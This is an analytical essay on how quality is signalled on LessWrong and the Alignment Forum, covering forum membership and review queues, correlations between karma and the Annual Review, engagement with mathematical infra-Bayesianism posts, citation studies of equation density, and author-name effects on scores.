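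The Alignment Forum is more like a conversation among invited people than like conference proceedings, so it is not a substitute for peer review. Members post what they choose, and referees don't assess their posts, even those that are forty pages long and full of theorems.

### Demski's dilemma

Demski, who had helped to design the system, explained why the standards were so vague. It is hard to know who will make a good member, so administrators who want to keep standards very high have to rely on personal judgement, which outsiders can't predict. The designers had hoped to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible. Non-members would be happy to post on LessWrong, and good work would still reach the Alignment Forum. Demski wrote of this plan, "Obviously this is not working very well at all".

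He was still reluctant to open the forum. Comments on LessWrong were good, but their quality might eventually decline, and it would be much harder to exclude people later than to admit them. After reading more of the thread, he agreed that the forum should be more open in Hase's sense, but he didn't know how to manage it without a lot of extra work.

A published checklist might not have helped much. If the administrators had asked for three promoted posts, some people would have written three posts to get in, and the number would have been a worse measure of applicants' judgement. But Hase had asked for examples and an acceptance rate, which show roughly how high the bar is without giving anyone a target. Demski's argument doesn't explain why the administrators couldn't publish those.

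### The queue and its results

Habryka drafted the review queue in the same thread. Non-members would submit work with a button, and it would appear on LessWrong immediately. An administrator would accept or reject it within three business days, explaining any rejection in one sentence. Immediate publication addressed his own objection to queues, since rejected authors would still have readers. When someone suggested that members review the queue together, he preferred to have staff run it first and find out what went wrong.

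The version that opened in August 2021 was nearly identical, and the AI Alignment Forum was still showing non-members the same rules in August 2026. It is unclear how well the policy works, because the administrators don't appear to have published how many submissions they receive, how many they accept, or how often they keep to three days. In *Issue with AI alignment*, a user who had read the guide's advice on membership complains that a chat with a moderator lapsed and that the team then ignored an email. This is a single, one-sided account, but it resembles Hase's.

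An administrator later had doubts about the forum, since the field had grown far beyond the group that founded it. The administrator rather wished that alignment researchers had somewhere else to go, and considered renaming the forum, starting a broader one, or closing it. In November 2026 the forum was still open under its old name and the 2021 rules.

### What the gate measures

Membership means that the administrators trusted someone's judgement at some point, usually because they had seen and liked that person's work. Nobody repeats the assessment for each new post, so a member who earned that trust with work on decision theory can publish on interpretability without review.

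Most authors on the forum aren't members. *Welcome & FAQ!* counts several hundred contributors by 2021 and at most a hundred members, which fits what Habryka told Hase. The count includes people with a single promoted comment, so members may still have written most of the posts. Readers can't assume that everyone who posts on the forum is a member. If the author of a post isn't a member, readers can infer that at least one promoter or administrator thought the post relevant and good enough, but not that this person checked the proofs.

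A post's absence from the Alignment Forum is much weaker evidence about its quality than its presence would be. The author may never have submitted it, the promoters may have missed it, or an administrator may have judged it good but off topic. The forum's stated aim, on its *Welcome & FAQ!* page, is to be a place where researchers want to read everything, "even at the expense of some false negatives".

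Promotion to the Alignment Forum can be much stronger evidence about a post's quality than the lack of it. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten non-members' alignment posts on LessWrong is excellent, and that promoters pick half of the excellent posts and 5 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 posts, they would promote 50 excellent ones and 45 others, so a promoted post would have a 53 percent chance of being excellent, about five times the original 10 percent. The 905 posts not promoted would include the other 50 excellent ones, so each would still have about a 5.5 percent chance of being excellent, roughly half the original rate.

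The real rates could be better or worse, and they surely differ between authors. If promoters mostly notice posts by people they know, a stranger's post can go unpromoted without anyone having judged it. A well-connected researcher's post is more likely to have been read by someone who could promote it, so its absence from the forum is a worse sign about its quality.

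## Does karma agree with what readers value later?

Karma agrees moderately with what LessWrong's users think of the same posts a year or two later. The best evidence comes from the site's Annual Review of old posts. After the first Review, which covered posts from 2018, a reader compared the Review votes with karma and found correlations between 0.36 and 0.46, depending on the method. A similar comparison on the EA Forum gave 0.47. All these figures have problems, some of which make karma look better than it is and some worse.

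### How the Review works

LessWrong describes the Review as "kind of like our site's peer review process". It takes place each winter and covers posts from the previous calendar year, so users began reviewing posts from 2024 in December 2025. The delay gives initial excitement about a post time to fade and readers time to notice its flaws.

The announcement of that Review, *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), says the site needs one because most work on LessWrong concerns questions that nobody can settle with a quick experiment, so users need another way to check whether the posts that excited them still make sense. The announcement's author, one of the team's sceptics about the Review, thinks it's probably worth the time anyway.

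For the first two weeks, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes, and a post needs two positive votes to advance. Users then write reviews for a month. Posts with at least one review enter a two-week final vote, and voters must skim the reviews before finalizing their votes. The team features about 50 of the winners.

Each voter has 500 points. The first unit of strength in a vote uses 1 point, the second uses 2 more, and the *n*th uses *n* more, so a vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points. A vote of strength 4 uses 10 points and one of strength 9 uses 45, whether positive or negative. A voter can cast fifty votes of strength 4 or eleven of strength 9, but can't go above strength 31 on a single post.

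Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, proposed this system in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* (2019). If every vote took the same number of points, people would put all their points into their favourite post. Because each additional vote for a post takes more points than the last, they stop when they would rather use those points on another post, so their ballot shows how much they value each one. Ordinary karma voting doesn't give voters a limited budget of points.

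One commenter worried that voters would give too few votes to posts they expected to win anyway, and thought *Embedded Agency* might do worse as a result, but "Embedded Agents", a post from that sequence, came first.

### The 2018 figures

Pace announced the outcome of the vote in *2018 Review* (2020). Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote, and 59 of the 430 eligible users did. They voted on 75 of the roughly 1,500 posts from 2018.

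In the comments, a reader reported a correlation of 0.355 between the posts' karma and their review totals. The correlation rose to 0.425 when the reader excluded one post that had attracted many negative votes because of who wrote it. The correlation between karma and final rank, probably also without that post, was -0.46, which is negative because first place has the lowest number. That calculation used ranks for the review results but raw scores for karma.

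The squares of these correlations are 13, 18 and 21 percent, so a straight-line prediction from karma leaves about four-fifths of the variation in later judgement unexplained, or a little more. If both measures followed bell curves, the post with more karma would also have the better review result in 62 to 65 percent of pairs. That makes karma useful for deciding what to read first, but someone using it to choose between two theory posts would be wrong more than a third of the time.

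Seventy-five posts is also a small sample. For a correlation of 0.425, the usual formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.6, so the difference between 0.36 and 0.46 isn't meaningful.

Readers disagreed about the shape of the relationship. One saw a fairly linear relationship up to about 150 karma and a much less clear one above that, and took this as weak evidence that popular posts gain votes because they are already popular. Another thought the relationship was linear throughout, except for three extreme posts at the top of the ranking. A member of the team said that until June 2018 every vote counted at the voter's full strength. If so, posts from the first five months of that year got more karma for the same amount of approval, which would make the relationship less clear even if nobody voted for posts because they were popular.

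The review totals were themselves noisy. The median post had 17 voters, and Pace estimated that changing a post's total by 10 to 15 points would move it about ten places. One voter with strong feelings could do that alone, and someone used 465 of their 500 points to vote against a post called "Realism about Rationality".

The team also mistakenly listed the posts with the fewest nominations first on the voting page for the first half of the voting period, and 15 to 30 percent more people voted on those than on posts further down. Pace thought that this and a small error in the number of points negative votes required had little effect. He trusted the ranking to within about ten places.

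This noise in the review totals lowers their correlation with karma. If a second group of 59 voters had produced totals that correlated 0.7 with the first group's, the correlation between karma and a noise-free review total would be 0.425/√0.7, or about 0.51. The 0.7 is only an illustration, because nobody has run the vote twice.

### Later Reviews

The Review has grown a lot since then, as the announcements for *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024), *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025) and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026) show. For the 2023 and 2024 Reviews, the fourth column counts only posts that ended with a positive total.

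| Posts from | Written | Nominated | In the final vote | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 1,500 | 75 | 75 | 59 |
| 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 168 | 333 |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 | 408 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | 363 |

These Reviews had several times as many voters as the first one, so they could give a better estimate. But neither the team nor anyone else appears to have published a correlation with karma for any of them. The only figure for LessWrong therefore describes posts that are now eight years old, from when the site was much smaller and many fewer people there wrote about AI for a living.

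A new figure would also be harder to interpret, because the same users' votes now count most in both karma and the review. Since the Review of 2023, the team has multiplied each review vote by the voter's strong-vote strength, so a typical long-standing user's vote counts as much as eight or nine newcomers' votes. The developer who made the change wanted to reward people who had shown good judgement over a long time, but didn't want to go too far because karma is "still a pretty messy indicator".

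Even before that, experienced users cast most of the votes: in the 2022 Review, the 121 voters with at least 1,000 karma, out of 333 in total, cast 56 percent. Most voters cast only a few votes each, and in the latest Review only 135 of the 363 voters cast six or more. One user complained that 500 points was far more than an ordinary reader could use, which gives extra influence to people who read nearly everything.

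### Whose later judgement?

Any test of whether karma agrees with what readers value later depends on which readers vote. In the Review of 2020, 211 users voted on 121 posts. *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022) reports that the announcement of microCOVID.org, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19 from everyday activities, won by a landslide among all voters. Users with at least 1,000 karma preferred "Draft Report on AI Timelines", Ajeya Cotra's attempt to forecast when AI would transform the world. Alignment Forum users also preferred it, by a wide margin.

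All voters and high-karma voters largely agreed on the top posts. Their top tens differed by a single post, which one group ranked tenth and the other eleventh. They disagreed over first place, but neither group had to be wrong, since a calculator that thousands of people could use during a pandemic and a long forecasting report are valuable in different ways.

The first Review had already shown a difference between Alignment Forum users and general voters that matters more for theory. "Are Minimal Circuits Daemon-Free?" made the overall top ten when the team counted only Alignment Forum users' votes, but missed the top fifteen in the general vote. The post asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could still contain a hidden optimiser with goals of its own. The specialists may have seen something that other voters missed, or they may care more about such questions. Either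 way, a researcher who relied on the general ranking would have underrated a post that researchers liked.

Pace had expected something like this. In his proposal for the voting system, he conceded that many users can't tell which alignment posts are good, and said that his own judgment came partly from trusting people such as Paul Christiano, Wei Dai and Abram Demski. He thought voters who couldn't judge a post would know it, and he was willing to trust them. But voters who rely on respected researchers, as Pace does, will tend to rely on the same ones when they vote for karma and when they vote in the Review.

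The Review also produces a single total for each post, which can't show whether voters thought it correct, novel or merely useful. A commenter on the proposal wanted two scales, one for importance and one for quality of reasoning, and tried them on the nominated posts. The two ratings were almost always the same. Perhaps important posts are usually well argued, but it's at least as likely that someone who admires a post will rate it highly on any scale.

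### The EA Forum's Decade Review

The EA Forum ran a similar exercise covering its first ten years, in which users scored posts from −9 to +9. About six months later, Nathan Young's *Karma Police* compared the results with karma. Young suspected that karma favours what the median reader can follow over specific, valuable criticism that is hard to check.

Young took the top 150 posts from the Decade Review and the top 371 by karma adjusted for the forum's growth. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.47, so each accounts for 22 percent of the variation in the other. He gave karma a passing grade. But more than half of the review posts weren't among the 371, and he assigned each of those a karma rank of 1,000.

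That choice largely determines what the 0.47 means. If exactly half the posts had been missing and the rest had been spread evenly over the 371 places, about 97 percent of the variation in the karma column would come from the difference between posts on the karma list and posts off it. If Young had used 372, the lowest rank number a missing post could have, the share would be 60 percent. His figure therefore mostly measures whether posts near the top of the Decade Review were more likely to make the karma list than posts near the bottom, and it gives little information about whether karma ordered the posts on that list correctly.

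Young's method treats a post in 380th place the same as one in 5,000th, so using the true ranks could strengthen or weaken the correlation. It would be stronger if, among the missing posts, those that did worst in the Decade Review also had the least karma, and weaker if their karma was unrelated to their rank.

The comparison also leaves out the opposite mistake, where a post got high karma but voters didn't rank it so highly in retrospect. At most 74 of the review posts were on the karma list, so at least 297 of the 371 high-karma posts weren't in the Decade Review's top 150. Even with perfect agreement, 221 would have been left out because the karma list is that much longer. The opposite mistake accounts for the other 76 or more.

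Young acknowledged these limits and invited others to improve his work. He also noted that the Decade Review probably undervalued posts that were very useful to a small group. Most agent foundations posts on LessWrong would be in that position.

### Why the figures could be too high or too low

Much of the agreement between karma and the Review may come from the same people voting in both. A user who overrated a post in 2018 for its confident tone may well overrate it again in 2020. That repeated error raises both scores and strengthens the correlation, but it isn't evidence of the post's quality. A much stricter test would use a second vote by different people, or by specialists who hadn't seen the karma.

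Readership also raises the figure. People mostly vote in the Review on posts they have read, and a post with high karma stays on the front page longer and gets more readers. Positive votes in the 2018 Review outnumbered negative ones by almost five to one, and the ranking used the sum of the votes. If thirty voters have read one post, ten have read another, and both groups give an average of +2, the totals are 60 and 20. The more widely read post ranks higher even though readers rated the two equally. Dividing each total by the number of people who had read the post would remove most of this effect.

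Selection, in contrast, weakens the measured correlation. Only three to five percent of a year's posts reach the final vote, and popular posts have the best chance. According to *The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents*, users can nominate anything, but posts with at least 100 karma are the default. If the correlation between later value and the logarithm of karma were 0.6 across the whole site, and the nominated posts were half as spread out on that scale, the correlation among nominated posts would be about 0.35, close to what the reader found in 2018. A post with little karma also needs someone who values it enough to nominate it, so the low-karma posts in the Review are unusually good for their score, which weakens the correlation further.

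The nomination rule also hides some of karma's failures. If a post gets 300 karma and everyone has forgotten it a year later, it never reaches the final vote, so it doesn't count against karma. A commenter on the latest announcement wanted an "anti-review" to look for posts that readers had loved but that turned out to be false or confused. Another reader noticed that writing a critical review of an unreviewed post puts it into the final vote, which gives critics a reason not to write one. A defender of the process answered that the forgotten posts are easy to find because they have high karma but don't appear in the results.

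If someone did that for the whole site and counted every post without a nomination as a zero, the fads would lower the correlation, but the thousands of posts with little karma and no nomination would probably raise it by more. Karma probably separates the top tenth of posts from the rest better than it orders the posts within that tenth.

So across the whole site, 0.4 may well underestimate how well karma predicts what LessWrong's users will value later. It could easily be too high as a measure of how well karma predicts research quality, because voters have the same blind spots in both votes. That problem is worse for agent foundations than for most subjects on the site, since few voters can check the work in either vote.

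### Evidence from outside the vote

Links avoid some of these problems. LessWrong lists the later posts and comments that link to each post, and it published a ranking by link count in December 2023. Linking takes more effort than voting, and an author who links to a theorem has usually found some use for it. Nobody seems to have published a correlation between links and karma, though.

Raw link counts would need a lot of cleaning before use. Older and more widely read posts collect more links, and people also link to posts they think are wrong. The results of the 2018 Review have 19 incoming links on one copy of the page. Several are from the team's announcements of later Reviews and books, and two are from comments on a post called "My Dating Plan ala Geoffrey Miller". In agent foundations, where a few people write much of the work, a link count would partly measure how often they cite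 themselves and each other.

Another test compares karma with one informed judge's estimates instead of a second vote. The researcher Nuño Sempere estimated the research value of some early winners of the EA Forum's prize for good posts, and another user compared his estimates with karma for eight of them. The correlation was 0.4, similar to the other correlations. With only eight posts, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9, and the sample included only prize winners.

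The most direct check on correctness also comes from the EA Forum. Rohin Shah had warned readers there not to treat karma alone as a sign of good reasoning, because any given high-karma post might well have significant flaws. Another user drew 20 high-karma posts at random and guessed that the chance of finding such flaws was about 30 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 10 to 50. The estimate rests on one person's opinion of what counts as a significant flaw, and the posts were about charity and policy as well as research. The user didn't check a matching sample of low-karma posts, so the exercise can't show whether high-karma posts are less likely to have significant flaws.

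## Do mathematical posts draw less engagement than readable essays?

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents that represent their uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* credits the theory to Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who built it for learners whose hypotheses don't include the truth, a situation that ordinary Bayesian theory handles badly.

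Few projects on LessWrong contain as much mathematics as infra-Bayesianism. The table compares some of its posts with "Embedded Agents", a hand-drawn account of the open problems in agent foundations, and with the long text version of the same material. The counts for the infra-Bayesian posts come from LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page in May 2026, and those for the other two posts come from its *Embedded Agency* page in June 2025.

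| Post | Year | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Embedded Agents" | 2018 | 228 | 41 |
| "Embedded Agency (full-text version)" | 2018 | 201 | 17 |
| Announcement of a beginners' video series on infra-Bayesianism | 2022 | 140 | 6 |
| Job advert for someone to help communicate infra-Bayesianism | 2022 | 130 | 22 |
| "Infra-Bayesian physicalism" | 2021 | 115 | 24 |
| "Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence" | 2020 | 111 | 62 |
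| "A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism" | 2023 | 109 | 9 |
| "New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory" | 2025 | 80 | 4 |
| "Basic Inframeasure Theory" | 2020 | 41 | 20 |
| "Belief Functions And Decision Theory" | 2020 | 22 | 7 |
| "Less Basic Inframeasure Theory" | 2020 | 22 | 1 |
| Each of five proof sections | 2020 | 8 | 0 |

The advert for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism has more karma than the post that introduced the theory. The paper announcement had 77 points and 4 comments in June 2025, and gained three points and no comments over the next eleven months. Eleven posts on the infra-Bayesianism page contain only proofs. Together they have fewer points than Kosoy's question about which skincare products have evidence behind them, which got 120, and none of the eleven has a comment.

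Even that small total may include few readers' votes, because the site upvotes each new post on its author's behalf. At Kosoy's 2025 karma, that vote is worth 8 points, and her two proof posts have 9 points each. But proof posts are appendices, and a reader who likes the theorem will probably upvote the main post instead.

In 2022 a commenter asked one of the field's founders for an opinion on infra-Bayesianism. The commenter would rather have evaluated Kosoy's claims directly, but thought that very few people could, and that this was why the forums had hardly discussed the theory. The comment counts only partly support this. The introduction has 62 comments, more than "Embedded Agents", but the later posts drew few. The commenter also had the impression that people who discussed the theory were fairly impressed, but those people had finished reading it, and readers who give up early rarely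 comment.

Any series loses readers as it goes on, so mathematics doesn't explain all of the decline. The illustrated series fell from 228 points for its opening post to a median of 99 for the next five, or 43 percent of the opening score. Scott Garrabrant's 2020 series on Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment, opened with 155 points, and his eleven later posts have a median of 35, or 23 percent. If 43 percent is typical, their median should have been about 67, roughly twice what it was. This compares only two series, so it gives only a rough idea of how much mathematics lowers a post's score.

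Three of those later posts have 24 to 26 comments each, though none has more than 34 points. A few people who understand a hard post can discuss it at length without changing its score much.

### The same author on different days

Comparing posts by one author removes the effect of reputation. Of the twenty posts on Kosoy's profile in June 2025, four present new theory, not counting posts that are only proof sections. These four average 67 karma and about 10 comments. Three others have nothing to do with AI (skincare, technologies that never caught on, and her marriage vows) and average 88 karma and 47 comments. The non-AI posts therefore got about a third more karma but nearly five times as many comments. Kosoy's readers seem fairly willing to upvote mathematics but have little to say about it.

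David Matolcsi's posts show a much bigger gap. On 28 February 2023 he published two posts on infra-Bayesianism in the same minute, each about half an hour's reading. The critical review in the table has 109 points. The other post, which compares the theory's performance guarantees with those of classical learning theory, has 9. Two months later he published two more on the same evening. The "very non-technical explanation" got 66 points, and an objection to one of the theory's principles got 22. The review and the explanation both offered something to people who wanted to know what to think of infra-Bayesianism without working through it, and there are many more of these people than of those who want to work through it.

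Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, compared his posts by effort, which is related to mathematical density but isn't the same thing. He reported a strong negative correlation between the time he spends on a post and its karma. He worked full-time for about a month on two posts about social status, which got 71 and 36 points, then wrote three posts in a few hours each, which got 57, 60 and 121. He thought a month's work fills a post with technical details that are boring to read, whereas a few hours' work produces stories, rants and speculation. In his view, the rigour that pleases academic referees, such as a thorough literature review, lowers a post's karma on LessWrong.

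Five posts are too few to establish a strong correlation, and one quick post accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the quick posts average 59 points and the slow ones 54. Still, the slow posts took him about twenty times the effort and didn't earn more karma.

Bloggers often make the same complaint. In *writing advice why people like your quick bullshit takes*, eukaryote (2025) describes coaching at Inkhaven, where residents publish a post every day for a month. Some were unhappy that hardly anyone read the researched pieces they had been meaning to write for years, while something they dashed off before midnight reached the front page of Hacker News. eukaryote argues that quick posts do better because they tend to be short and casual, take a side, and assume no more background than the author has, while an expert who has spent years on a subject forgets what other people don't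 know.

The ratio of quick posts to ambitious ones may explain some of the residents' surprise. If three of someone's thirty posts are ambitious and success is pure luck, their most popular post will be a quick one nine times out of ten.

Kaj Sotala, a long-standing LessWrong author, replied with a list of his own posts that doesn't fit the complaint. Of the six he called high-effort, three did poorly (2, 44 and 57 points) and three did very well (241, 295 and 336). The six averaged 162.5 points, and his one low-effort example, on not ignoring bad vibes from people, had 163. He thought the three successful posts had one thing in common, which was that he had written them specifically for LessWrong's readers. One of the unsuccessful posts made a narrow technical point about genetic fitness, and he learned from the comments that its main claim had been unclear.

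Another commenter found that the posts with the most research and thought behind them were also the most popular, with one exception. In a more extreme case from an older LessWrong discussion, a user had written a chapter-by-chapter review of Judea Pearl's book *Causality* and a short post on Simpson's paradox. The user estimated that the review had taken more than fifty times as much work. The review got 52 times as much karma, but both posts had 19 comments.

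LessWrong's readers don't seem to penalize posts for effort or length, since the full-text version of *Embedded Agency* takes 54 minutes to read and has nearly as much karma as the illustrated version. Short posts can also score badly, as "Against Infrabayesianism", a one-minute post from 2025, did with −15 karma.

### How broad appeal turns into karma

Most people who vote on a post upvote it, so a post's score depends heavily on how many people feel qualified to vote. Two EA Forum staff members, Lizka and Ben, made this argument about the site after looking at its ten top posts of 2022. All ten were about the effective altruism community, although community posts received less than a third of the year's total karma. A specialist in animal welfare and a specialist in forecasting may have no opinion on each other's work, but both belong to the community and will vote on a post about it.

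The year was unusual because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of the movement's largest sources of money, collapsed in November 2022, and people had a lot to say about that. But Lizka and Ben also expected the pattern on less newsworthy subjects. They imagined an author who gets a few questions on a post about a problem with randomised trials, then gets an opinion from everyone on a quick post about the forum's font. An author who sees this happen repeatedly may conclude that readers care more about fonts than about randomised trials.

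Lizka wrote in an unpolished draft that a post's total usefulness is roughly the number of readers multiplied by how useful it is to the average reader. Voters can express only a little of how useful they found a post, because each can give at most one strong upvote, however much they learned.

Suppose a theory post is worth 100 units to each of five researchers and an essay is worth one unit to each of 500 readers, so each is worth 500 units in total. If all five researchers cast 8-point strong upvotes, the theory post gets 40 karma. If one in ten of the essay's readers casts a regular 2-point upvote, the essay gets 100 karma, without anyone voting carelessly or unfairly.

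Lizka thought this was basically fine as long as everyone who needed the niche post saw it, but it often left the front page too soon. Some EA Forum users defended the result more warmly. One argued that high karma is useful to general readers because it means a post is both interesting and accessible. If the top posts were all long treatises on niche topics, she would learn less from a post's score about whether she would get anything out of reading it. She also thought that bad posts rarely get high karma, though many good posts don't get it either.

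Another user said they read mostly community posts because those take less energy, but give nearly all their upvotes to technical posts to encourage people to read them. If many voters did the same, the bias would be weaker than the model predicts.

A reader can upvote a proof out of respect but needs something to add before commenting, and a careful author has already dealt with the easy objections. A commenter on eukaryote's essay summarised the advice for attracting comments as "step 1: be wrong". Lizka similarly argued that a post merely saying its author dislikes the font will often get more replies than one that cites five studies on dyslexia and lists reasons to doubt them. A theorem may get no comments because nobody read it or because readers found nothing to correct.

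### What early users said they wanted

Early Alignment Forum users wanted to see new theoretical research more often than any other type of post, rating it 4.4 in the survey from the AI Alignment Forum guide. The developers asked them to imagine seeing one post a day and say how often they wanted each type. A 3 meant once every month or two, a 4 once every week or two, and a 5 a third of all the posts they saw.

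New machine-learning research scored 4.2 and informal discussion of research methods scored 4.1, but with 34 respondents, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Formal work with only a doubtful connection to alignment scored 3.5, so these users didn't want mathematics for its own sake.

The survey and the karma scores are compatible. The 34 respondents were early users of a site for alignment researchers, while most votes on a LessWrong post come from a much broader public. Asking for a theorem every two weeks also takes less effort than reading one. And the theory category would have included "Embedded Agents", which has theoretical content but almost no formulas.

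### Equations and citations

Nobody appears to have measured whether equations lower a post's karma. Researchers have measured how equations affect citations in academic journals, where the incentives are different but there is a similar concern that equations put readers off.

*Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists* (Fawcett and Higginson, 2012) examined all 649 papers published in 1998 by three leading journals of ecology and evolution. It compared the number of equations per page, counting those set on their own lines, with the number of citations by other researchers up to May 2011. After adjustment for paper length and journal, each additional equation per page was associated with 22 percent fewer citations (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 34 percent).

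They then separated theoretical from non-theoretical citing papers by searching titles and abstracts for the word "model", a rough method that was right about 85 percent of the time. The drop came from non-theoretical papers, which gave 35 percent fewer citations for each additional equation per page in the cited paper's main text. Citations from theoretical papers showed no such drop, and these papers tended to cite long, equation-heavy papers more.

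Equations in an appendix did not appear to reduce citations, and the biologists recommended moving some there. But the interval for that result runs from 35 percent fewer citations to 52 percent more, so the study is weak evidence that appendix equations do no harm. The infra-Bayesian authors put their longest proofs in separate posts, in line with that recommendation, but the main posts are still hard to read.

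The 22 percent may also overstate the drop for papers of ordinary length. In the biologists' model, each extra page multiplies the effect, a factor of 0.78, by about 1.02. Judging by the other published coefficients, 22 percent is the estimate for a paper of zero pages, and the drop at ten pages would be only about 5 percent. The change with length could be due to chance. But *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?* (Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas, 2015) summarises replies from several critics, including Gibbons, who allowed for differences in length and density between journals and found that citations rose with equation density.

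Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, accepted the correlation and blamed the readers. They also doubted that citation counts measure how well a paper communicates or how valuable it is. Upvotes, which take far less effort than citations, are even worse measures of both.

Equations should deter physicists less than biologists. Kollmer and colleagues examined the first 1,000 articles from each of two volumes of *Physical Review Letters*, from 2005 and 2010. The journal limits papers to about four pages and has no appendices, so length can't distort the comparison much. When they grouped the papers as the biologists had, citations fell slightly as equations became denser, but they dismissed the decline because it was well within their error bars.

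Those error bars showed the standard deviation, which measures how much individual papers differ. The uncertainty in an average is much smaller, a tenth of the standard deviation for a group of 100 papers. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, ran a regression on the same physics data and found 6 percent fewer citations for each additional equation per page, or 8 percent among papers with fewer than 100 citations. They also calculated that 45 moderately cited, equation-heavy papers would have gained 476 citations in total if they had had half as many equations per page.

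In *Reply to comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016) answered that the data were too noisy to show a trend and that a correlation wouldn't show a cause anyway. The biologists have the stronger argument about noise, since a regression on 2,000 papers can detect a trend too small to see on a graph. But the physicists are right about causes, because a paper full of equations may be about a narrower question, and deleting the equations wouldn't widen it, so the 476 extra citations are a guess.

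If the findings carry over to LessWrong, equations would put off general readers but not specialists. The penalty would then depend on who votes, and most LessWrong voters aren't specialists. It might still be smaller than in ecology, because many LessWrong users are programmers or have some mathematical training.

### Four reasons for a low score

A mathematical post could score low because readers are neglecting good work, because the work is good but useful to only a few people, because the author explained it badly, or because the work isn't very good. The infra-Bayesian posts contain some evidence for each of these explanations, which call for quite different responses.

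Some of the evidence that the writing is unclear comes from the theory's creators. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel's forum name) and Kosoy now advise newcomers to start elsewhere, because the 2020 sequence uses obsolete notation and they didn't design it for teaching. In 2022 they advertised for someone to help communicate the theory. In 2023 John Wentworth offered $500 to anyone who could explain it in the language of game theory, which suggests he hadn't found such an explanation.

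They now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which begins with the motivation, teaches ordinary reinforcement learning, and then generalises it. If bad exposition had been the main obstacle, her posts should have done much better. The motivating post has 57 points, the one on reinforcement learning 29, and the first with the new mathematics 41, the same as "Basic Inframeasure Theory". The comparison is imperfect because the newer posts came out five years later, when the idea was no longer novel. Even so, it suggests that bad exposition wasn't what kept most of the non-voters from voting for the original posts.

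Readers may have been right to skip these posts. Someone who isn't going to work on learning theory loses little by not reading a 61-minute post on it, and the researchers who need it can find it without karma. eukaryote once summarised an 83-page report on biosecurity, and hardly anyone cared, but a major funder in the field later told eukaryote at an event how useful the summary had been. In the post's karma, that would have counted as one vote at most.

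Only people who have understood infra-Bayesianism can judge whether it is weak work, and we can't infer the answer from votes. LessWrong users gave Matolcsi's critical review almost as much karma as the introduction it criticised. They may have agreed with him, or may just have been grateful that somebody had checked the work.

The high score of "Embedded Agents" is just as ambiguous. One user, who couldn't follow the formal work well enough to work out the intuitions behind it, nominated the post for the Annual Review because it explained them. Another said the sequence was the first thing that made them feel they understood MIRI's research. A novelist with no technical background found it easy to follow. These are good reasons to upvote an explanation, but they don't show that the research programme behind it is better than Kosoy's.

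### A study that would separate them

Someone with access to LessWrong's data could learn much more by comparing mathematical and readable posts that the same author published within a few months of each other, as with Matolcsi's pairs, and repeating this for several authors. They would record each post's displayed equations per thousand words, its length, and its place in any series. They would also need to know how many people opened each post and how many reached the end, figures that only the site's staff are likely to have.

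The researchers would then pay specialists to rate the posts without seeing the karma. The specialists would score the content separately from the clarity, and say whether they had already read the post and whether they could have used it. Each explanation predicts something different for the low-scoring mathematical posts:

| Explanation | Content rating | Clarity rating | Readership |
|---|---|---|---|
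| Neglect of good work | High | Adequate | Many specialists who could use it haven't seen it |
| A correctly small audience | High | Adequate | Most specialists who could use it have read it, and few others have |
| Unclear writing | High | Low | Many people open it and few finish |
| Weak work | Low | Any | Any |

The hardest part would be finding specialists who neither wrote the posts nor work with the people who did. The study would also need roughly 90 mathematical posts and 90 readable ones to detect a 25 percent penalty reliably, if a typical post is within a factor of two of its author's average. Infra-Bayesianism alone couldn't supply that many, so the study would have to cover most of agent foundations.

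It still couldn't separate the effect of the equations from the effect of the subject, which was also the weakness of the citation studies. An experiment could separate them, using a suggestion from one reply to the biologists to put mathematical details in drop-down boxes within the text. LessWrong could show half of a post's visitors the full derivations and the other half a version with the derivations folded away, then compare how many people in each half finish the post and upvote it. If the folded version does no better, the equations aren't what is reducing the post's votes.

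## Does a well-known author's name raise the score?

It probably does, although nobody appears to have measured by how much on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. There is little evidence from the forums beyond one odd case where an author's name seems to have lowered a score. Better evidence comes from studies of academic peer review, a community of internet engineers and a Reddit-like site, which compared how people judge work when they can and can't see who wrote it.

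An author's name could raise a post's karma in four ways. *LessWrong FAQ* (Ruby, 2019) explains that users can subscribe to an author and get a notification about each new post. People browsing the front page may open a familiar author's post before a stranger's. They may also judge the text more kindly than if a stranger had written it. Finally, the site adds the author's own vote, which is worth more if the author has more karma.

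Readers don't have to recognise the name, because hovering over it shows the author's karma, join date and number of posts. The FAQ's guidance is to vote on individual posts and comments rather than on the people who wrote them. Its example is someone downvoting a user's whole history, but an admirer who upvotes everything an author writes breaks the same rule.

### The author's own vote

The developers described automatic votes in *LW Update 2018-07-01*, though the FAQ doesn't mention them. From then on, a new comment started with its author's normal upvote, while a new post still started with a strong upvote. A user who described their voting habits in 2022 or later reported the same default for posts.

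A newcomer's post starts at 1 point, and a post by someone with 25,000 karma starts at 10. If ten readers then add 2 points each to both posts, the scores are 21 and 30, which looks like a difference in quality. After a hundred such votes on each post, the scores are 201 and 210, and the gap is negligible. The head start matters most for posts that get few votes, as many mathematical posts do.

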